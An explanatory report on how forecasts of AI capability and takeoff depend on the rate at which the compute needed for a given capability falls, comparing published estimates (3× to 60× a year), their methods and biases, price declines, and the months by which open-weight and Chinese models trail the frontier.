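# How AI capability and takeoff forecasts depend on the assumed rate of catch-up

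## What is a catch-up rate, and where does it enter a forecast?

AI forecasts estimate when systems will reach some level of ability, how fast progress will be after that, and how soon the ability will spread beyond the first developer to reach it. Many include a catch-up rate, a number for how quickly a capability that one developer has reached becomes reachable by others or with less computing power. Researchers use the phrase for two related quantities that are not interchangeable. One is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model with an existing capability. The other is the speed at which a developer or country behind the frontier (a follower) catches up with the one at the frontier (the leader).

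Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of these floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

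More compute, better algorithms and better training data all generally make a model more capable. Researchers usually express the gain from algorithms and data as compute saved. Software progress, in this sense, is improvement that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, but Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks that name is misleading because much of the gain plausibly comes from data.

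In an early measurement from OpenAI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They also defined effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software since a base date. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest experiments grew about 300,000-fold and software efficiency about 25-fold, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. A team using only 2012 methods would have needed 25 times as much compute to match the largest experiments of 2018.

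### Compute catch-up and frontier software progress

Better software lets developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better software and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. A capability can therefore spread widely while the same few developers stay in front.

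If better software only shifted the curve of capability against compute sideways, a single rate would describe both catch-up and frontier progress, but the curve's shape probably changes too. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, therefore separates the two. The compute catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for an already reached capability falls each year. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure it directly. Frontier software progress is the amount by which better software raises the best attainable capability at a given level of compute. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on how capable a 2012 method, for example, would have become with 2018 quantities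 of compute. Scher points out that if somebody had trained such a model, later models that matched it with less compute would count as catch-up. The usual workaround is to train a family of small models with the old method, fit a curve of performance against compute, and extrapolate.

There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Part of that saving arises because researchers normally count only the student's compute. Synthetic data, which is training material written by an existing model, works in much the same way. Neither technique does much for the frontier. A developer whose best model took 10^25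 FLOP to train can distil it into a model that needs less training compute, but cannot use distillation to get a better model from another 10^25 FLOP.

Distillation has limits even below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

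Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release. These cases do not show how much followers gained from knowing the result was possible and how much from any technical hints the leader revealed, but the distinction hardly matters for measuring catch-up.

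Frontier progress could instead be faster than catch-up if compute has steeply diminishing returns at the frontier. Suppose that ten times more compute, with the old software, would bring only a slight improvement. A new algorithm that brings the same improvement then counts as a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. Hernandez and Brown had a related worry about their own figure. It measures catch-up from the day a capability first appears, so it misses all the software progress that made the capability feasible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used, or more.

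Some software improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's saving was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this trend continues at larger scales, large developers have gained far more from the Transformer than small ones have. But that conclusion depends heavily on extrapolation, because the experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier run.

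*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence that the two rates differ. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, from software shared across the field, and from the individual developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared software progress was worth a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, the least compute that reached a score of 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. A score of 15% is low, and the result depends too much on the choice of developers to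 use either figure in a forecast. Still, the compute needed for old capabilities clearly fell much faster than shared software advanced the frontier.

### From a yearly factor to a waiting time

Published estimates of the compute catch-up rate run from about 3× to 60× a year, as *The Closing Window* (2026) notes in a discussion of how long governments can restrain AI by monitoring large training runs. To see what such a factor means in practice, convert it into a wait. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is 1/r^t of what it was. For a developer with 1/k of the original compute, the wait is therefore

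t = ln k / ln r years.

With a tenth of the compute (k = 10), the wait is about 25 months at r = 3, 10 months at r = 16 and 7 months at r = 60.

| Compute available, as a share of the original | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 16× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1/10 | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1/100 | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |
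| 1/1,000 | 75 months | 30 months | 20 months |

Because of the logarithm, raising the yearly factor 20-fold, from the lowest published estimate (r = 3) to the highest (r = 60), shortens the wait by less than a factor of four. The difference is smaller still if the developer's compute is also growing. If its compute budget grows by a factor g each year, the wait becomes ln k / (ln r + ln g). At g = 5, the recent growth rate for the largest training runs, a developer that starts with a tenth of the compute waits about 10 months at r = 3 and 5 months at r = 60, a difference of about a factor of two.

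The formula is optimistic in assuming that the developer can use each software improvement as soon as it exists, and that the final training run is the only work required. Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that instantly knew how to copy a rival's method would need perhaps three months to train a new model. It also notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

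### A follower closing on a leader

The gap between a follower and the leader has to be measured separately from the compute needed for an old capability, because either can shrink without the other. When OpenAI distils a flagship model into a "mini" version, the capability takes less compute, but OpenAI's rivals are no closer to catching up. A follower can also narrow the gap by buying more chips, even if the compute requirement stays the same.

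*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development. It measures capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. When the leader in the model reaches 0, the follower is at about −0.058.

- The capability gap is the distance between them on the scale, 0.058.
- The calendar lag, or raw lead, is the time since the leader was where the follower is now: six months.
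- The diffusion rate is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, here 10.6%.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped now. It comes to 12 months.

A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that is standing still, because the follower has less and less left to learn as the gap closes. Diffusion gives it about 0.006 on the scale in the first month, but only about 0.003 a month by the time the gap has halved. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but by the end almost all of it comes from the follower's own slower research. Gan chose the six and twelve months to match a published scenario and then worked out the diffusion rate that would produce them, so the 10.6% rate illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of any real country.

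How a follower catches up also affects whether it can pass the leader. Epoch AI considers three routes for a laboratory short of compute: innovating on its own, copying the leader's innovations, and training on the leader's outputs. Only the first can take it past the frontier, so a high diffusion rate can bring a follower very close without making it likely to overtake.

### The forecasts that use these numbers

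The most familiar forecasts predict when a capability will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a set success rate. It extrapolates the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to take over all of a developer's coding, and then estimates when growth in training compute and software will supply that much. This calculation should use the rate of frontier software progress. A higher rate supplies effective compute sooner, but it also raises the estimate of how much is needed. If software has been improving faster than the forecaster thought, then past growth in time horizons also took more effective compute, and so will reaching the milestone. Adjusting the rest of a model so that it still matches the observed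 data is called re-fitting.

Takeoff is the period from AI that automates much of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, although some authors define it by economic effects. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guesses that this requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If training compute stayed fixed and software progress did not accelerate, software alone would provide that increase in about eight years at 3× a year, or a little over two years at 60×. A forecaster who uses a compute catch-up rate as the rate of software progress can therefore shorten the forecast takeoff by years without any evidence about the frontier.

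AI progress may well accelerate. In a software intelligence explosion, it does so because AI improves its own software, without more hardware. In many models, whether this happens depends on the returns to software R&D, which are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the returns are above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Forecasters estimate these returns partly from past software progress, so the yearly rate also affects forecasts of whether an explosion will happen.

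How long a lead lasts depends on both kinds of catch-up, because a follower may be short of both compute and knowledge. Forecasts of world economic growth include a more loosely related rate, the speed at which countries behind the technological frontier catch up with those at it.

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs, one at a time or together, and records how much the output changes. It shows which uncertain inputs strongly affect a forecast and which could be very wrong without affecting it much.

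## How quickly does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but says this guess might change from day to day. To estimate the rate, researchers need the release date, capability and training compute of existing models. Outsiders often know the compute only roughly. Most benchmarks also stop being useful within a year or two, because the newest models get nearly everything right.

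Researchers turn such data into a yearly rate in two main ways. Some fit a statistical model relating capability to compute and time. Others choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Different choices within one method can change the estimated rate almost as much as switching methods.

### Fitting a statistical model

The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Each result measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Earlier research had found an equation for how this error depends on a model's size and training data:

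L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better software works like extra parameters and extra text, so their version of the equation multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time. They then estimated the growth rates that best matched the results. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

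Across about 90 versions of this equation, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is a 2.8× reduction per year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, including the training that produces reasoning models. The trend also implies a 22,000-fold reduction in compute between 2014 and 2023, but this is an extrapolation, because the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction. Such examples could hardly exist, since few people trained language models with much compute in the early years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a similar range, 2× to 6× a year, based on research published in 2024.

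To include newer models and skills, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores by 179 models. They then related capability to compute with a simple equation:

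C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Find k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168.
2. Subtract k ln F from each model's capability, which leaves b. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year.

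Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute each year.

Software progress in this calculation is whatever growth in capability compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in k therefore ends up in the estimate of software progress, and the exponential magnifies it. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20×. The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 differs, and only 12 models determine k. They also tried several other approaches:

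| Approach | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, average of three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Main method, with distilled models included | 5× | – |
| Following the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| One k for all models, following the most capable | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One k for all models, following the best software | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
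| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Lines through models of similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The two estimates that use one k for all models are probably too low. Developers increased compute and improved software during the same years, so fitting a single line through all the models attributes some of the gains from software to compute. The regression includes the release date, but the two effects are still hard to separate because compute and software grew together, so its narrower interval is not a good reason to prefer it.

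*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar calculation using time horizons instead of benchmark scores. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models with ten times the training compute had time horizons a little less than three times as long. Dividing the yearly growth in time horizons by this return on compute gives the growth in effective compute. Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves software progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

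This estimate has the advantage of including post-training and measuring progress on realistic work. But its match with the older figure of 3× is only weak support for that figure, because its interval extends to 37× and so also fits most of the higher estimates.

### Drawing lines through the most efficient models

Aaron Scher, writing for MIRI, used a simpler method. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The models date from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), the method works as follows:

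1. Find the first model to reach that score.
2. Among later models that reach it, keep each one that used less compute than every model before it.
3. Plot the compute of these record-setting models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.

| Score | Models that reach it | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year | Range when Scher leaves out one record-setter |
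|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× | – |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× | – |
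| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× | – |

The median slope is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average on the logarithmic scale, with less weight on the two lowest scores and none on scores above 45. The result was 57×, rounded to 60× in the post's title. More than a quarter of that average comes from the 45-point row, which covers less than seven months. Without that row, the average would be about 25×. Scher's overall guess, which also takes other research into account, is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

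The last column of the table comes from a leave-one-out test. Scher removed one record-setting model at a time, worked out which models then held the records, and refitted the line. In every row but one, the slope stayed at about 8× or more whichever model was removed. Scher concluded that outliers are not the main reason for the high rates. That seems right for the lower end of the ranges, but the upper end is almost meaningless. At 40 points, the slope ranges from 9× to 17,000× depending on which model is removed.

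Some of this instability comes from measuring over short intervals. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. The difference between the models reflects the two companies' different methods and amounts of compute, not a fivefold improvement in software in one month.

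Errors in the compute estimates also bias the measured rate. A model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to set a record and pull the line down. An overestimate usually has no effect, unless the model was the first to reach its score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because the database had incorrect compute figures for a few models, which Scher then corrected.

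Scher's main results use only compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". Including the less certain estimates barely changes the weighted average, at 55×, but raises the median to 70×. With only the "confident" estimates, the average is 47× and the median is 13×. Individual rows change much more. At 10 points, the yearly reduction in compute goes from 70× to 1.2× when only "confident" estimates are used.

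The starting points of the lines are also a problem. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Weaker models had almost certainly passed the lowest of these scores earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but Epoch AI had no compute estimate for it. The 5-point line therefore starts from a model that was far more capable, and probably used far more compute, than a score of 5 required.

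Ho, Denain and colleagues used the same method as a check and considered its results less reliable than their main estimate. Scher disagrees because that main estimate depends on a value of k estimated from only 12 models. Both criticisms are fair. Drawing lines requires fewer assumptions about how compute relates to capability, but each slope then depends on only a handful of models.

### Do a few inefficient models drive the result?

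In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 accounted for most of the high rate. The critic thought both companies had made up for inefficient methods by using a great deal of compute. A trend line that starts with such a model falls steeply once a more efficient developer reaches the same score. The critic expected that without these two models, Scher's method would give results similar to those of earlier research.

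If the critic was right, matching Grok 3 with less compute might be much easier than matching a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one number could not describe both. A government that wants to know how soon others could reproduce a dangerous capability would then need to know which kind of developer had reached it first.

When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Llama 3.1-405B set a record at only one score, and it was not the most influential model there. The 30-, 35- and 40-point lines include neither model and still show the compute needed falling by 16× to 26× a year.

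The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it significant that removing what was probably a single influential model, Grok 3, could lower the average from 57× to 44×. The critic preferred the median for this reason. Scher granted that the data leave out important models whose compute is unknown. If the data had included OpenAI's o1, it would have reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with less compute, and the 45-point line would have been less steep.

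By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their argument suggested. The critic thought that 3× a year was too low for catch-up, and that 16× to 26× a year was a reasonable, or slightly high, estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a benchmark score was falling. The critic's remaining doubt was whether benchmark scores and training compute still measure the right things.

### Biases that more data would not remove

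Developers may tune newer models to do well on well-known benchmarks. A small model could then match an older, larger one on the test while being worse at ordinary work, and the estimated rate of compute catch-up would be too high. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' performance on benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with their performance on other benchmarks. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the published group, a difference small enough to be chance. For comparison, the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year. This only tests whether companies favour the benchmarks they publish, not how well benchmarks in general reflect useful work.

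A related problem is that the tests have changed. Scher's index heavily weights tasks in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models score badly and seem to have needed a lot of compute for what they could do. Scher defends this weighting by arguing that people in 2026 will care about the tasks of 2026. That is reasonable for estimating what a useful model will cost, but the index does not measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed set of old abilities falls.

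Estimates differ on whether to count distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Scher included them, arguing that followers can and do learn from existing models. Including them makes more sense for the compute catch-up rate, though not for frontier software progress. Nobody outside the companies can reliably tell which models are distilled. Ho, Denain and colleagues suspect that even o3, a leading OpenAI model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

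The 2024 estimate leaves out the benefits of post-training, which makes software progress look too slow. Most of Scher's figures have the opposite problem, because they include those benefits but count only the compute for pre-training. Scher believes that post-training usually adds less than 10% to that compute, although Grok 4 is an exception. The omission will matter more if developers spend a growing share of their compute on post-training. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that early reasoning models brought about a 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests, but too few figures on post-training compute are public to work out a yearly rate.

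Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of more than 40× a year. But the newer model produced about 60 million tokens (pieces of text) in answering the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the test cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

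Part of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore offset by higher running costs. Scher considers this a minor issue for dangerous uses, because a determined attacker can easily afford a few dollars per task. The critic agreed that running costs would hardly matter if the tasks models do today were catastrophically dangerous, but thought models were still far from that point. For now, the critic preferred to consider the most demanding tasks with economic value, where running costs do matter. For such tasks, training compute alone is not enough to judge how widely a capability can spread.

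Differences between developers also affect the statistical estimates. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could make the paper's estimate of software progress much too high or too low. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the method will overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate software progress. The error is reversed if those developers have poor software. Ho says that, by Whitfill's calculation, progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found.

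Even in a simple comparison of compute, the result depends heavily on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues measured how much the compute needed to reach a modest score fell. Averaged over the full 29 months of their data, the fall was about 5× a year among major developers and 41× a year when smaller ones were included. Most of these methods also assume the same saving at every scale of training, although some improvements help large runs much more.

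### Newer evidence and a dated forecast

Simple comparisons suggest that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least a few-fold each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and similar models, Epoch AI calculates a reduction of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's guess of 10× is higher because it is meant to include post-training.

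At 10× a year, the software of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho is uneasy about this implication because the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better data could explain part of it, but Ho is not convinced that design and data together explain all of it.

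A larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the rate varies by skill. It covers about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimates the highest score that models typically reach on each of six tasks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four tasks, the estimates from earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the highest score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

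This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for every capability. If the requirement fell that fast, the same amount of compute should produce noticeably better results each year, unless scores were already close to their maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues did find such an improvement, a median gain of about 0.4 capability units a year at similar training compute. They also say their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning. A high overall rate may partly reflect the skills developers have worked on hardest.

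Scher made a forecast that could test the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction. Their central forecasts differed by less than a factor of two, although they disagreed about the method.

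The date has passed, but the current index cannot be used to test the prediction. Artificial Analysis has since changed the set of tests, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same capability. A fair test would require scores for the efficient models of 2026 on the ten original benchmarks and good estimates of their training compute.

Forecasters would have learned less than they might hope even from a clear result, because the predicted ranges were wide. Scher's 80% interval, from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, included both a 3-fold and a 60-fold reduction in compute. The critic's interval, from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, included the 60-fold reduction but not the 3-fold one.

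### Why falling prices give a different rate

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they have fallen very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. At the start of 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for about 0.04 cents a question.

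That 750-fold drop is much faster than 13× a year, apparently because prices fall fastest when a capability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (2026), Epoch AI found that prices fell about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75× and 5× a year. A forecaster who applies the 13× average will therefore underestimate how fast prices fall for a new capability and overestimate it for an old one. The 13× figure is also based on a short period, since Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated to earlier years, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* (2026).

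A price can fall without any change in the compute needed for training, because chips get cheaper and competition reduces developers' profits. A company with the only model capable of some task can charge extra until others catch up, which may explain part of the early drop. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To try to remove the effects of competition and cheaper chips, the researchers looked only at open models, where competition keeps profits low, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

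Even this 3× describes the efficiency of running models, and there is no simple way to convert it into training compute. If the cost of an answer depended only on the number of parameters, and developers always increased training data in proportion to model size, training compute would fall with the square of the price. A 13-fold price drop would then imply a 169-fold fall in training compute. But developers often train a small model on far more data than this, using more training compute to get a model that is cheaper to run.

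Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend on whether price is measured per token or per task. Scher found that the price per token for a given index score fell about 37-fold a year at the median and 82-fold on the weighted average. These figures are far above Gundlach and colleagues' 5× to 10×, which account for the number of tokens each model uses. A reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them. Scher treated the slower fall in the cost of whole tasks as a small reason to lower the estimate of how fast training compute falls.

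Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates, one for running models and three for training them, into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. This is the lowest recent central estimate, but Tadepalli and Scher asked different questions. Tadepalli wanted to know how much more research AI systems could do each year on the same chips, so the estimate is based mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls. For a follower that has to train its own model, the relevant rate is the one for training compute, which could be considerably higher.

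## How many months behind are the followers?

Researchers also measure the lag in calendar time directly, because falling compute requirements alone do not show how far behind a follower is. Most recent measurements compare closed models, which run only on servers the developer controls or approves, with open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models about two to eight months behind the best closed ones. Chinese developers are a similar distance behind American ones, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Some open-weight models are American, however, such as Amazon's Ergo, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

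### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the developer published the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind by this method when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

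Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period, which includes the waits between releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous, because an open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

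Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It estimated the model's capability from the difficulty of the tasks the model solved, then looked for an American model of similar capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses much the same method for a newer Chinese model.

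*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but only a nearly seven-month-old one on the 32-step attack.

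Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares trends in METR's time horizons. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, campaigns for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags for particular skills.

| Date of estimate | Follower | Metric | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | Best Chinese models | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
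| October 2025 | Best open-weight models | Index of many benchmarks | 3 months on average since January 2023 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | 6 months | CAISI |
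| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Time horizon | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 months (2 at release) | Raschka |
| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 6 months | Raschka |

These figures disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag on hacking had shrunk by July. Epoch AI's general figure grew slightly. CAISI's chart shows Chinese models falling further behind, while the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May.

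Extrapolating the lag is even riskier. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* found in June that the lag was shrinking on one popular index but that its average across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On the date in the title, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

### A small difference in score can be many months

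According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Yet on Epoch AI's index, every leading model since 2023 has been American.

Stanford's comparison uses Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. The percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. According to Epoch AI, voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the cheaper GPT-5 mini by about the same margin, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse at tasks that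 need a lot of knowledge. Two models can therefore have similar Arena scores and still show a real difference on harder work.

Percentages are no more reliable on other scales. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi's score was 28% lower. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which Raschka used, Kimi scored 337 and Claude scored 368, so Kimi's score was only 8% lower.

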